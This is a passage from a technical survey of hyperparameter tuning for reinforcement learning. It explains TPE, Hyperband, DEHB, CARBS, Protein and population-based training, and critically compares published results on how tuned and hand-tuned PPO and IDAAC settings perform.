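Basic TPE uses only the ranking of the trials. This helps in reinforcement learning, where a collapsed agent may score −1,000 or −100,000, because the trial goes into the bad group either way. But a lucky run enters the good group and draws later candidates towards it. By default, Optuna 4.0 estimates each hyperparameter's density separately, so TPE cannot represent dependencies, such as a high learning rate that works only with large minibatches, unless the user switches on a joint mode.

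TPE searches more locally than its early descriptions suggest. Watanabe points out that the ratio ranks candidates by their probability of improvement, although Bergstra and colleagues presented it as a form of expected improvement. TPE would therefore favour candidate A in the example above. A smaller good group makes it explore more. On one mathematical test function, TPE needed about 500 evaluations to find the best region when the good group was a fixed share of all trials, and about 100 when the group grew only with the square root of the number of trials. One test function cannot show which rule is better for PPO, but this result shows that one setting of the tuner can change the number of evaluations a search needs fivefold.

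### Stopping weak trials early

A tuner can also save compute by ending bad runs before they finish. Optuna's median pruner, which Raffin used alongside TPE, stops a trial if its intermediate score is below the median of earlier trials at the same point.

Successive halving is more systematic. It trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best ones, trains those for longer and repeats. The original version dropped the worst half each time, and later versions usually keep a third. Take 27 random configurations and a full run of 27 units:

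- 27 configurations train for 1 unit each, and the best 9 continue;
- 9 train for 3 units each, and the best 3 continue;
- 3 train for 9 units each, and the best one continues;
- 1 trains for the full 27 units.

Each stage uses 27 units, so the search uses 108, the equivalent of four full runs. Training all 27 configurations to the end would take 729. If the surviving runs resume from saved checkpoints instead of starting again, the search uses 81.

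For a PPO run of a million timesteps, one unit is about 37,000 timesteps. With the robot-task batch size of 2,048 transitions, the first cut removes two thirds of the configurations after 18 of about 490 batches.

Some configurations that score poorly at that point would have finished best with full training. An agent with a low learning rate may improve slowly but steadily, pass the early leaders halfway through and finish with the highest score. If it ranks fifteenth after one unit, successive halving drops it permanently. Awad, Mallik and Hutter (2021), in *DEHB*, note that for this reason the method may never find the best configuration, however much compute it gets.

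In reinforcement learning, a configuration can start slowly for several reasons. A high entropy coefficient lowers return early on, because the agent acts more randomly, but may raise it later through better exploration. Long rollouts give few policy updates in a short run. If rewards are sparse, the early ranking may contain no information. In Puffer Maze, one of the environments from PufferAI, the agent gets a reward only at the end of a maze. Until some agent gets there, all 27 configurations score zero and the cut is random. The best configuration survives one such cut with a probability of 1 in 3, and three of them with a probability of 1 in 27.

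Differences between seeds also make early stopping less reliable. In the sweeps by Eimer and colleagues, good configurations learned quickly when averaged over five seeds, which supports early stopping. Individual seeds were much less regular, with sudden crashes and a few exceptional runs. A tuner that trains one seed per configuration stops configurations based on these irregular curves.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, describe the underlying choice. With a fixed budget, a tuner can try many configurations briefly or a few for longer, and the better option depends on how soon the learning curves separate, which nobody knows in advance. Hyperband therefore runs successive halving several times, with different starting lengths. These runs are known as brackets. For the example, they look like this:

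| Bracket | Starts with | Continues with | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 configurations at 1 unit | 9 at 3, 3 at 9, 1 at 27 | 108 |
| 2 | 9 at 3 units | 3 at 9, 1 at 27 | 81 |
| 3 | 6 at 9 units | 2 at 27 | 108 |
| 4 | 4 at 27 units | nothing | 108 |

In total, Hyperband tries 46 configurations using 405 units, the equivalent of 15 full runs. The last bracket is plain random search, so it doesn't cut slow starters early. But it draws new configurations and doesn't retry those that the first bracket dropped. If 5% of the search space consists of slow starters that win in the end, there is only a 19% chance that the bracket's four draws include one. Hyperband therefore reduces the harm from early cuts but doesn't eliminate it. According to Awad and colleagues, it is guaranteed to be at most a constant factor slower than random search.

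Li and colleagues recommend aggressive cuts for compute-heavy problems with many hyperparameters. They argue that if a researcher has compute for only about as many full runs as there are hyperparameters, finding a good configuration without aggressive cuts is impossible. Tuning eleven PPO hyperparameters with compute for ten full runs is such a case. But the more aggressive the cuts, the more they favour configurations that learn quickly at the start.

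Hyperband still draws its configurations at random and learns nothing from one bracket to the next. DEHB, the method that Awad and colleagues developed, replaces most of the random draws with differential evolution. To create a new configuration, it takes three existing ones and computes

$$v = x_1 + F \cdot (x_2 - x_3)$$

with *F* = 0.5 in their experiments. Suppose the learning rates of the three are $10^{-3.5}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the calculation works on the exponents. The new exponent is −3.5 + 0.5 × (−3 + 4) = −3, so the new learning rate is 0.001. DEHB then mixes the result with an existing configuration, taking each hyperparameter from one or the other with equal probability, and keeps the mixture only if it scores better than the configuration it would replace.

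DEHB keeps a separate population for each training length. In the first bracket, it promotes the best configurations at one length directly to the next length up. After that, it uses them as parents for new configurations at the longer length. Each population also evolves on its own, so the search at full length can make progress even if short runs are misleading. Choosing a new configuration takes a small, constant amount of computation, while the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials.

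The shortest training length remains a weak point. Eimer and colleagues set it at one hundredth of a full run, or 10,000 timesteps for a run of a million. In their PPO search space, the rollout length ranges from 256 to 4,096. With one environment, an agent with the shortest rollouts has learned from 39 batches by then, while an agent with the longest has learned from two. Ranking agents at this point would favour short rollouts regardless of how well they perform in a full run.

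### Taking the cost of each trial into account

The tuners described so far treat the length of a full run as fixed. But the number of timesteps is a hyperparameter too, as are the network's width and the number of epochs, which also affect how long a run takes. A tuner that maximises only the score will drift towards longer and larger runs. Dividing the predicted improvement by the compute a trial needs leads instead to too many trials that use little compute.

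CARBS, short for Cost-Aware Pareto Region Bayesian Search, looks for the best score at each cost level. Fetterman and colleagues developed it at the company now called Imbue, and Imbue's *Scaling Laws For Every Hyperparameter Via Cost-Aware HPO* gives a shorter account. Protein is PufferAI's simplified successor to CARBS. Both companies are describing their own tools, so their accounts are better evidence of how the methods work than of how well they perform.

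CARBS builds on the Pareto frontier, the set of trials that no other trial beats on both score and training time. If three trials score 0.6 in 10 minutes, 0.8 in 40 minutes and 0.7 in 60 minutes, the first two are on the frontier, but the third is not because the second scored higher in less time.

CARBS draws its candidates at random from around the frontier trials, which keeps the search local and avoids the endless exploration of large spaces. It then fits three Gaussian processes. One predicts a configuration's score *S*, one predicts its cost *C*, and the third, *F*, predicts the best score available at a given cost. The third model learns only from the frontier trials. CARBS ranks candidates by

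$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; S(x) - \max\left(F(C(x)),\; F(c)\right)\right)\right]$$

This is expected improvement, measured against the frontier at the candidate's own cost instead of against the best result so far. For each suggestion, CARBS draws a cost *c* at random, and $F(c)$ sets a minimum score to beat, so that low-cost trials with small gains don't use up the whole budget. CARBS multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks with distance from the frontier, and by the predicted probability that the run will not crash. It models crashes separately because recording them as zero scores distorts the score model near the point where, for example, memory runs out.

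A trial with a lucky seed can enter the frontier and mislead the search. CARBS therefore reruns frontier configurations at regular intervals and uses each one's average score. When Fetterman and colleagues tuned PPO on Ant without these reruns, CARBS did not find the same relation between cost and score.

PufferAI dropped the frontier model mainly because the Gaussian processes were noisy. At best, the trained models predicted whether a score would rise or fall, but not by how much. The CARBS formula subtracts one model's prediction from another's, and no method that relied on such a difference worked in PufferAI's tests.

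PufferAI also objects that the reruns are too slow to correct scores inflated by lucky seeds. By default, CARBS uses one trial in five for reruns, so rerunning each of five frontier trials once takes 25 trials. Until then, one lucky score can distort a model fit to only five data points.

If all three of CARBS's models were exact, no configuration could score above the frontier for its cost, so the expected improvement would be zero for every candidate. CARBS would then in effect choose at random from around the existing trials, even if the frontier model correctly predicted that longer runs would score much higher. Exact models don't occur in practice, but according to PufferAI, a confident and wrong frontier model has the same effect.

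Protein keeps the models of score and cost and still draws candidates from around the frontier trials. It ranks them by

$$w(x) = S(x) \cdot \left(1 - \left|\alpha U - C(x)\right|\right)$$

*S* is the predicted score on a scale from 0 to 1, and *C* is the logarithm of the predicted cost, scaled so that the highest-cost trial so far is at 1. *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, and α is 1.25. The product αU is a target cost, and a candidate loses value in proportion to the distance between its *C* and the target. The table shows the results for three invented candidates and three targets.

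| Candidate | Predicted score | Predicted cost | *w* at target 0.1 | *w* at target 0.6 | *w* at target 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.45** | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | **0.80** | 0.40 |
| Expensive | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.54 | **0.81** |

Over many draws, the tuner would pick the short candidate about 17% of the time, the medium one 43% and the long one 40%. The target lies above 1 whenever *U* exceeds 0.8, so a fifth of the trials aim for run times longer than any tried so far. If the longest trial took ten times as long as the shortest, the target can be up to 77% above the longest trial's run time. This keeps the search moving towards longer runs, even when the models fit perfectly.

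The tradeoff is that Protein gives no bonus to regions with few trials, because its formula uses only the predicted score and ignores the model's uncertainty. PufferAI found that the uncertainties its Gaussian processes learned were meaningless. Exploration now comes only from the random target and the random candidates. Lucky trials can still join the frontier and attract candidates, but they no longer distort the standard Protein uses to judge every other trial.

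PufferAI tested Protein on three artificial tasks, each with a single hyperparameter and a score that rose with cost. Two of the tasks had 20% noise. Protein solved all three, while random search failed because it never tried high-cost settings. The tests check the weaknesses that PufferAI had identified in CARBS, but they don't show how Protein performs with eleven hyperparameters that interact.

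### What a person still decides

With automatic tuning, a researcher designs the search instead of choosing the configurations. The most important choice is the search space, since a tuner cannot find a value outside it. The PPO search space that Eimer and colleagues published has eleven hyperparameters, including minor ones such as a limit on changes to the value function. It leaves out γ, so a tuner using that space could not correct a bad γ. PufferAI ranks γ among the three most important hyperparameters, and the tuned values of γ for Walker2D and Humanoid differ widely.

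The sampling distribution within each range also affects which values a tuner tries. Raffin samples the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws fall below the library's default of 0.0003. Uniform sampling over the same range would put 91% of draws above that default. Eimer and colleagues sample the entropy coefficient uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so about 98% of random draws are larger than 0.01, the value used in the original PPO paper's Atari experiments.

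For γ, Raffin samples uniformly between 0.97 and 0.9999, giving horizons between 33 and 10,000 steps. Only 3% of the draws have a horizon of more than 1,000 steps. Sampling 1−γ on a logarithmic scale would raise that to 40%. Either choice is valid, but a task with long delays would probably look much harder for PPO under uniform sampling. Unlike random search, TPE and Gaussian processes can move away from a poor distribution over time.

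Raffin advises widening a range if the best trials lie close to its limit. His best trial had γ = 0.971, just above the lower limit of 0.97, so by this rule the next search should allow smaller values. CARBS needs only a starting value for each hyperparameter, not limits, but the user still has to choose which hyperparameters to include.

The researcher also chooses how to score trials. Raffin's trials lasted 40,000 timesteps, so his search favoured configurations that learn Pendulum quickly, and longer trials might have favoured others. How the tuner rescales scores also matters. PufferAI points out that in Breakout, which has a maximum of 864 points, 550 and 570 mean much the same, while a win rate of 0.999 means a tenth as many losses as 0.99. In PufferAI's tests, rescalings that helped with one shape of score curve hurt with others, so Protein maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest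 to 1. The researcher also chooses how many seeds to run per trial. More seeds make each score more reliable, but they multiply the compute needed and, as Raffin notes, make it harder to stop bad trials early.

Tuning budgets tend to be small. Imbue cites an informal 2022 survey in which at least two thirds of researchers used fewer than 25 trials. With 25 random trials, the chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of the search space is 72%.

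Tuners have settings of their own, such as the share of trials TPE counts as good, the shortest run length and the fraction of runs kept in Hyperband, and α in Protein. Most users leave these at their defaults, which seems safe for some of them. Li and colleagues report that Hyperband's results depend little on the fraction kept. Leaving the shortest run length at its default is riskier in reinforcement learning, because that setting determines how many runs that learn slowly at first get dropped.

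A thorough search can still fail to find a usable configuration. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained PPO to adjust the population size of an evolutionary algorithm while it ran, and tuned PPO with SMAC, a model-based tuner. Tuning made learning steadier, but no configuration gave an effective policy. This failure is better evidence of a limit in PPO than the failure of a few hand-picked configurations would be, though only for the search space and budget they used.

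A short text can record all these choices: the hyperparameters with their ranges and distributions, the score, the budget, the tuner and its settings, and the seeds. A second team can then repeat the search, though the tuner may try different configurations. When several trials run in parallel, the next suggestion from TPE or a Gaussian process depends on which trials have finished. CARBS and Protein usually measure cost in training time, so a faster graphics card changes which configurations they try. Only random search and a fixed grid produce the same list of configurations every time.

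## Tuning while the agent trains: population-based methods

Random search, TPE, Hyperband and Protein all look for one configuration that the agent keeps throughout training. There may be no good fixed configuration, because the learning problem changes during a run. A robot collects different data once it can run than when it could barely stand. A high learning rate may speed up early training and later ruin a policy that already works.

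*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar shift for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Planning only a few steps ahead makes sense while the model is poor, but the agent can gain from planning further as data accumulates and the model improves.

### One configuration or a schedule

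Eimer and colleagues define the two search problems formally. In algorithm configuration, the tuner looks for a single configuration $x^*$ in the search space $X$:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x \in X} \; \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[c(A(i; x))\right]$$

Here *i* is an environment, $A(i; x)$ is a training run in it with configuration *x*, and *c* is a cost, such as the negative return. In dynamic algorithm configuration, the tuner looks for a rule ψ that picks a configuration at each point in training, given the environment and the current state of the run:

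$$\psi^* \in \arg\min_{\psi \in \Psi} \; \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[c(A(i; \psi))\right]$$

The simplest such rule is a schedule, a list of configurations with the time at which each takes effect. A fixed configuration is a schedule that never changes, so the best schedule is at least as good as the best fixed configuration. But the best schedule is much harder to find. If a run has 20 intervals with three possible learning rates in each, there are about 3.5 billion schedules.

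### How population-based training works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, avoided training each schedule from the start by trying new values on partly trained agents. Population-based training (PBT) works as follows:

1. Start a group of agents in parallel, each with its own random weights and a randomly drawn configuration.
2. Train every agent for an interval. The reinforcement learning experiments used 1 to 10 million steps.
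3. Rank the agents by their average return over the last ten episodes.
4. Replace the weights and configuration of each agent in the bottom 20% with those of a random agent from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
6. Continue training from the copied weights, and repeat from step 2 until the run ends. The best agent is the result.

Suppose four PPO agents train for three rounds of 250,000 timesteps, and only the learning rate varies. After each round, the worst agent copies the best one. The returns in the table are invented.

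| Agent | Round 1: learning rate, return | Round 2: learning rate, return | Round 3: learning rate, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001, 40 | 0.0001, 80 | 0.00064, **320** (copied D) |
| B | 0.0003, 90 | 0.0003, 210 | 0.0003, 300 |
| C | 0.001, **150** | 0.001, 190 | 0.001, 210 |
| D | 0.003, 20 | 0.0008, **230** (copied C) | 0.0008, 270 |

After round 1, D copies C's weights and multiplies C's learning rate of 0.001 by 0.8. After round 2, A copies D's weights and learning rate, and multiplies the learning rate by 0.8 again. A finishes first, but its weights descend from C's and were trained at 0.001, then 0.0008, then 0.00064. A's original learning rate of 0.0001 did not contribute to the result. The original A's return had doubled between rounds 1 and 2, but its weights were replaced, so we don't know what return it would have reached.

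PBT needs many agents because the starting values have to cover the search space well. In the example, a learning rate multiplied by 0.8 at each reduction takes about ten reductions to fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. In tests on four Atari games, Jaderberg and colleagues found that ten agents were too few. On Ms. Pac-Man with ten agents, PBT scored 5,509 and random search scored 5,635. With 80 agents, PBT scored 9,001 and random search scored 6,506.

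PBT also selects agents only by their current scores. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this can lower performance later in training, and that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run before reducing it.

### PB2 and BG-PBT

Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, replaced the random multiplication with a prediction. Their method, PB2, copies weights as PBT does, then chooses the new hyperparameters with a Gaussian process. The model predicts how much the return will rise over the next interval, based on every agent's gains so far. Since a value that helped early may not help later, the kernel also shrinks with the time between two observations. For configurations *a* and *b* from rounds *i* and *j*:

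$$k_{\text{time}} = k(a, b) \cdot (1 - \omega)^{|i-j|/2}$$

At ω = 0, old results count in full. At ω = 0.1, the similarity between results ten rounds apart is 59% of what it would be without the time factor. PB2 estimates ω from the data and picks the configuration that maximizes predicted gain plus a multiple of the uncertainty. If several agents need new configurations at once, it lowers the uncertainty near those it has already chosen, which spreads out the choices.

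PB2 can therefore jump to any point in the search space, so it needs fewer agents. Parker-Holder and colleagues tuned four PPO hyperparameters on four control tasks, with a million timesteps per agent and ten seeds. With four agents, PBT scored lower than random search on three tasks, while PB2 beat random search on all four, though only by about 1% on one. On the walking task Hopper, the scores were 1,492 for PBT, 1,638 for random search and 2,346 for PB2. In another test, they set the upper limit on batch size far too high, at a fifth of all the training data. PB2 still reached a median return of 203, while PBT reached −12.

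BG-PBT, from Wan, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training*, extends PB2 to 15 hyperparameters: nine for PPO, and six for the size and type of its policy and value networks. It makes two main changes:

- **Trust regions.** New configurations must lie in a region around the best current one. The region grows when its suggestions do well and shrinks when they do badly. This makes a large search space manageable and avoids sudden jumps in the middle of training.
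- **Generations.** PBT cannot copy weights between networks of different shapes. When progress stalls, BG-PBT therefore starts a new generation of agents with different networks and trains them partly to imitate the best old agent, a technique called distillation.

Wan and colleagues tested BG-PBT on seven robot tasks in Brax, a fast physics simulator. Trust regions and better handling of whole-number hyperparameters raised the average score above PB2's on all seven. Letting the network architectures change as well raised the average further on five tasks but lowered it on Humanoid from 10,359 to 9,171.

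### How much does the schedule itself help?

Wan and colleagues also compared BG-PBT with a model-based tuner that searched for one fixed configuration. The tuner trained 50 full runs one after another, using about six times the compute of BG-PBT's eight agents, but BG-PBT scored higher on five of the seven tasks. The schedules BG-PBT found lowered the learning rate and increased the batch size. The learning rate dropped quickly on Ant and much more slowly on UR5e, a robot-arm task, so one hand-made schedule would probably not suit both.

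This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because BG-PBT also copies weights and changes networks. Jaderberg and colleagues separated some of these effects on four tasks from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, with 20 agents each. Averaged over the four tasks, the best agent reached 58% of human performance with random search, 55% when PBT copied only weights, 43% when it copied only hyperparameters, and 68% with full PBT. Hyperparameters that suit a strong agent may not suit a weaker one, which would explain why copying them alone gave a lower score than random search.

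They also trained agents from the start with the values PBT had reached at the end, and these did worse than the full method. In *Population Based Training for Data Augmentation and Regularization in Speech Recognition* (2020), a model that used only the final data-augmentation values did much worse than both the PBT run and the untuned baseline. These tests show that the final values cannot replace the schedule. They do not rule out another fixed configuration, because values that suit the end of training may be bad at the start.

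Population-based methods sometimes produce hardly any schedule. When Eimer and colleagues ran PB2 on Acrobot and Pendulum with the larger search spaces, the winning agent's configuration changed at most once in most cases, although PB2 had 20 opportunities to change it. This may be because PB2 gives new configurations only to the worst-performing agents, here one in eight per round. An agent that does reasonably well from the beginning can therefore keep its first configuration to the end.

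In the Acrobot schedule that Eimer and colleagues report, PPO's learning rate falls from 0.005 to 0.000003 for the final phase. Such a small learning rate would barely change the weights, so the drop probably did more to preserve a good policy than to improve it. Schedules may matter more in runs as long as the 150 million timesteps Wan and colleagues used.

### Adjusting hyperparameters by gradient

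Some methods change hyperparameters during a single run, without a population. They treat the updated weights as a function of a hyperparameter such as γ and calculate how a small change in it would have affected the agent's loss after the update. A gradient step then adjusts the hyperparameter alongside the weights. Eimer and colleagues cite STACX, a self-tuning algorithm from 2020, and a later generalisation called bootstrapped meta-learning. These methods avoid the extra experience that a population needs, but they require access to the algorithm's gradients and add computation. The resulting hyperparameter schedule is also specific to one run.

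### Can a reader replay a schedule?

A paper that tunes with PBT cannot report its hyperparameters as a table of fixed values. To describe agent A in the example, it would have to list three learning rates and when they changed, and explain that the weights came from C by way of D. Even a complete schedule leaves out the selection at each copying step, which dropped agents that had been unlucky or had collapsed. Jaderberg and colleagues name this selection as a benefit of PBT, because an agent that explores luckily soon passes its weights on to others. A single new agent that follows the same schedule is not replaced if it is unlucky or collapses.

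Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, tested this by replaying the best schedule from each of eight runs of IPBT, their variant of PBT, on single networks with new weights and seeds. The replays matched the original runs on three image-classification tasks. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy was 73.0% in the original runs and 73.4% in the replays.

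On Humanoid, where the schedules controlled PPO, replaying them lowered the score from 9,272 (interquartile range 8,831 to 9,737) to 6,939 (4,372 to 8,887). Someone who followed a published schedule exactly could therefore get less than half the reported return.

The same experiment suggests that copied weights are not the main cause. Chebykin and colleagues also replayed the winners of ASHA, a parallel form of successive halving that never copies weights between agents. Its score fell from 8,241 to 6,197, also about 25%. In both cases, the original score was the best of several noisy runs, while the replay was a single run. This is only one task, but the similar drops indicate that noise in PPO training accounts for much of the loss.

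Chebykin and colleagues conclude that in unstable settings such as reinforcement learning, it may be better to treat PBT as a way to train weights than to find hyperparameters. A second team would then check a result by rerunning the whole population on new seeds. The team would need the search space, the population size, the interval and the copying rule, and its agents might still copy one another in a different pattern. In the original PBT, agents don't wait for each other, so the speed of each machine can affect which agents copy which.

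### Whether tuned values transfer

Lambert and colleagues compared fixed and changing hyperparameters in model-based reinforcement learning. They used random search and Hyperband to find fixed configurations, and two versions of PBT to find schedules, the second of which lets agents return to earlier configurations. Fixed configurations transferred better, both to new runs on the same task and to other tasks. They attribute this to the many more choices in a schedule, each of which makes the result more likely to fit only one environment, or even one run.

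The study also found evidence in favour of schedules. In most environments, the configurations that ranked best in short runs had little or no advantage in longer ones, and sometimes the ranking reversed. If the best configuration depends on the length of the run, a fixed one must be a compromise. Eimer and colleagues, by contrast, found that good configurations tend to learn quickly. The results may differ because model-based agents also have to train a model.

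Tuning also exposed a flaw in the benchmark. On HalfCheetah, a simulated robot meant to learn to run, the tuned agent chained cartwheels and became so fast that the simulator broke down. A researcher who used the same hyperparameters in a more realistic simulator would have little reason to expect the same gain.

### Counting the population's experience

In the example with four agents, the winner's weights trained for 750,000 timesteps, but the population used three million. A learning curve that plots the winner's return against its own timesteps leaves out three quarters of the experience. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, each of the eight agents trained for 150 million timesteps, so the population used 1.2 billion, plus the extra experience for distillation. A baseline that trains a single agent for 150 million timesteps uses an eighth of the 1.2 billion and cannot keep the best of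 eight runs.

Comparing PBT with random search on the same number of agents avoids this problem, as both Jaderberg's and Wan's teams did. With equal compute, a population's advantage can shrink or vanish. On four of the seven Brax tasks, random search did as well as or better than PBT and PB2, which Wan and colleagues attribute to small populations copying mediocre agents too early. To check whether the extra experience explained BG-PBT's lead, they also cut its training budget roughly in half, and it still beat the other automatic methods.

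The compute total should also include tuning the population-based method's own settings. Chebykin and colleagues tried four intervals between copying steps, from 1% to a third of the run. The older PBT variants did best with long intervals on Humanoid and short ones on Hopper. Choosing the best of four intervals for each task, with eight agents per run, takes the equivalent of 32 full training runs. IPBT starts with short intervals and doubles them whenever progress stalls, so it needs only eight runs. It beat four of the five older variants even after their intervals had been tuned, and its difference from the fifth, BG-PBT, was not statistically significant.

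The right score to compare also depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a training procedure produces a strong Humanoid agent from a given total of experience, IPBT's 9,272 is the relevant score, and rival procedures should get the same total experience. If it claims that PPO with a certain schedule outperforms another algorithm in a single run, the replay score of 6,939 is fairer.

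## Automatic tuners against hand-tuned settings: results and costs

Most tests of tuners compare one tuner with another, but a researcher who already has a published configuration needs to know whether a search will find a better one and how much compute it will take. Eimer and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in 2023. They took six difficult tasks with existing hand-tuned settings, used four automatic tuners to search for better settings, and compared the results on fresh seeds.

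### Six tasks with hand-tuned settings

Three of the tasks were the Brax robots Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, which the agents learned with PPO. The other three were Bigfish, Climber and Plunder from Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. The agents learned these with IDAAC, an extension of PPO designed for levels the agent has not seen in training. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) introduced IDAAC, which trains separate networks for the policy and the value function and adds two terms to the policy's objective, so it has more hyperparameters to tune than PPO.

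The hand-tuned settings for Brax were the defaults in its training code, one configuration for all three robots. For Procgen they were the settings in IDAAC's released code, which differ from game to game. Raileanu, who co-wrote the IDAAC paper, also worked on the tuning study.

Eimer and colleagues gave random search, DEHB, PB2 and BG-PBT a budget of 16 full training runs each, and then 64. They repeated each search three times, scored configurations on five tuning seeds and tested the winners on ten other seeds. The table gives the mean return on the test seeds. A dash means the paper lists no score.

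| Method | Budget | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Bigfish | Climber | Plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | | 3,448 | 6,904 | 3,235 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| DEHB | 16 | 4,288 | 4,928 | 3,167 | 11.9 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| DEHB | 64 | 4,696 | 8,039 | 5,205 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Random search | 16 | 5,165 | 3,646 | 753 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Random search | 64 | 669 | 950 | 325 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
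| PB2 | 16 | – | – | – | 3.4 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| PB2 | 64 | – | – | – | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| BG-PBT | 16 | – | – | – | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| BG-PBT | 64 | 3,196 | 456 | 132 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

Eimer and colleagues summarised these scores as mean ranks, where 1 is best:

| Method | Brax, 16 runs | Brax, 64 runs | Procgen, 16 runs | Procgen, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
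| Hand-tuned | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| PB2 | – | – | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| BG-PBT | – | – | 3.8 | 2.7 |

DEHB ranked first in every column, but random search and BG-PBT ranked behind the hand-tuned settings in every column where they appear. Random search got worse with four times the budget, falling from 5,165 to 669 on Ant, probably because a longer search has more chances to pick a configuration that was just lucky on the tuning seeds.

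BG-PBT's poor result is weaker evidence about the method, because Eimer and colleagues left out its restarts to stay within the budget. They expect it to do much better with more compute. Chebykin and colleagues later found BG-PBT the strongest of the older population-based variants when nobody had tuned the interval between copying steps.

DEHB's lead over the hand-tuned settings is smaller than the ranks suggest. On each task, the best method and every method within one standard deviation of it got rank 1. At 64 runs, the hand-tuned settings tied with DEHB on four of the six tasks, including Plunder, where they scored 11.8 and DEHB scored 8.7. On Bigfish they missed a tie by 0.1 points, which accounts for the whole difference between the Procgen ranks of 1.0 and 1.3. By mean score alone, DEHB won four of the six tasks with 64 runs and two with 16.

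The Procgen ranks for 16 runs also don't follow from the published scores. Under the paper's rule, the hand-tuned settings should get 1.3 instead of 2.0, and DEHB should get 1.0 or 1.3, depending on how one Climber score was rounded. BG-PBT's 3.8 can't be the average of three whole numbers. The ranks of DEHB and the hand-tuned settings match the scores in the other three columns.

Both the tuners and the hand-tuned baselines had disadvantages. On Brax, DEHB could choose a new configuration for each robot, while the baseline had to use one for all three. The Brax paper doesn't report how much effort went into that configuration. On Procgen, the tuners' search space excluded the hand-tuned values for one setting, the number of policy updates between IDAAC's value network updates. The hand-tuned interval was 32 for Bigfish and 8 for Plunder, but the tuners could only choose an interval between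 1 and 5.

A more serious problem is that the hand-tuned IDAAC agents scored far lower than IDAAC did in its original paper. Raileanu and Fergus reported 18.5 on Bigfish, 8.3 on Climber and 23.3 on Plunder, averaged over ten seeds. In the tuning study, IDAAC with the settings from its own code scored 6.8, 4.1 and 11.8. None of the tuners' test scores came close to the original figures either. The comparison within the study could still be fair if something in the new setup lowered every score, but it doesn't show that DEHB can improve on IDAAC at its published level.

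### How much less compute the tuners used

The main claim of Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu's blog post *Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning is Easy, Actually* is that tuning tools are "outperforming Grid Searches with less than 10% of the budget". The figure comes from comparing DEHB's 64 runs with the IDAAC grid's 810, which gives 7.9%.

Both numbers are less certain than they appear. The IDAAC paper lists three values for each of three hyperparameters and six values for each of the two loss weights, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 × 6 = 972 combinations. It doesn't give the number of seeds per combination. A count of 810 would fit if one of the weights had five values.

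The tuners' 64 runs almost certainly don't include repeat runs with different seeds. PB2 had a population of 16 agents for the small budget and 64 for the large one, so one seed per agent uses the whole budget. With five tuning seeds per configuration, a 64-run search takes 320 training runs, about 40% of 810. Running the search three times takes 960, but only a researcher who wants to measure the tuner's reliability needs to do that.

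The saving depends on how many seeds the grid used. DEHB needed about 40% as many training runs as the grid if the grid used one seed per combination, and about 8% if it used five. The tuners save compute in both cases, and they take little time to choose configurations. BG-PBT, the slowest, needed less than two hours in total for the large budget, and the others stayed under five minutes.

This calculation is not possible for Brax because the number of runs behind the default configuration is unknown. The claim about compute therefore rests on three Procgen games, and the hand-tuned settings had the higher mean score on two of them.

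### Ten runs on two small tasks

The ten-run searches by Eimer and colleagues, with PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum, also show how each tuner performs as the search space grows. The table gives the incumbents' average cost over five repetitions for each number of hyperparameters searched (lower is better). The one-hyperparameter space contains only the learning rate, and PPO's three-hyperparameter space adds the entropy coefficient and the number of epochs.

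| Tuner | Acrobot, 1 | Acrobot, 3 | Acrobot, 11 | Pendulum, 1 | Pendulum, 3 | Pendulum, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 72 | 71 | 71 | 119 | 112 |
| Random search | 78 | 80 | 83 | 89 | 401 | 144 |
| PB2 | 94 | 193 | 305 | 207 | 106 | 78 |

On Acrobot, DEHB did equally well in all three search spaces, so tuning ten extra hyperparameters did not hurt its performance. On Pendulum, it did best when tuning only the learning rate. Each enlargement of the search space made PB2's results worse on Acrobot and better on Pendulum. These opposite trends may be partly noise, because PB2's results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 186 around the mean of 305.

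For comparison, the team had swept three hyperparameters on each task, one at a time, using 25 settings with five seeds each, or 125 runs per task. The best single run in the sweeps had a cost of 81 on Acrobot and 117 on Pendulum. With a budget of ten runs, the tuners' average incumbent matched or beat the best sweep run in 10 of the table's 18 cells.

This is decent evidence that a short automatic search can replace a modest manual sweep on an easy task, but weaker evidence about the size of the gain. The sweeps were meant for studying the hyperparameters, and nobody used their results to choose a next round of values, as a person tuning by hand would. The incumbents' scores also come from the same single seed used to select them.

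### What the makers of tuners report

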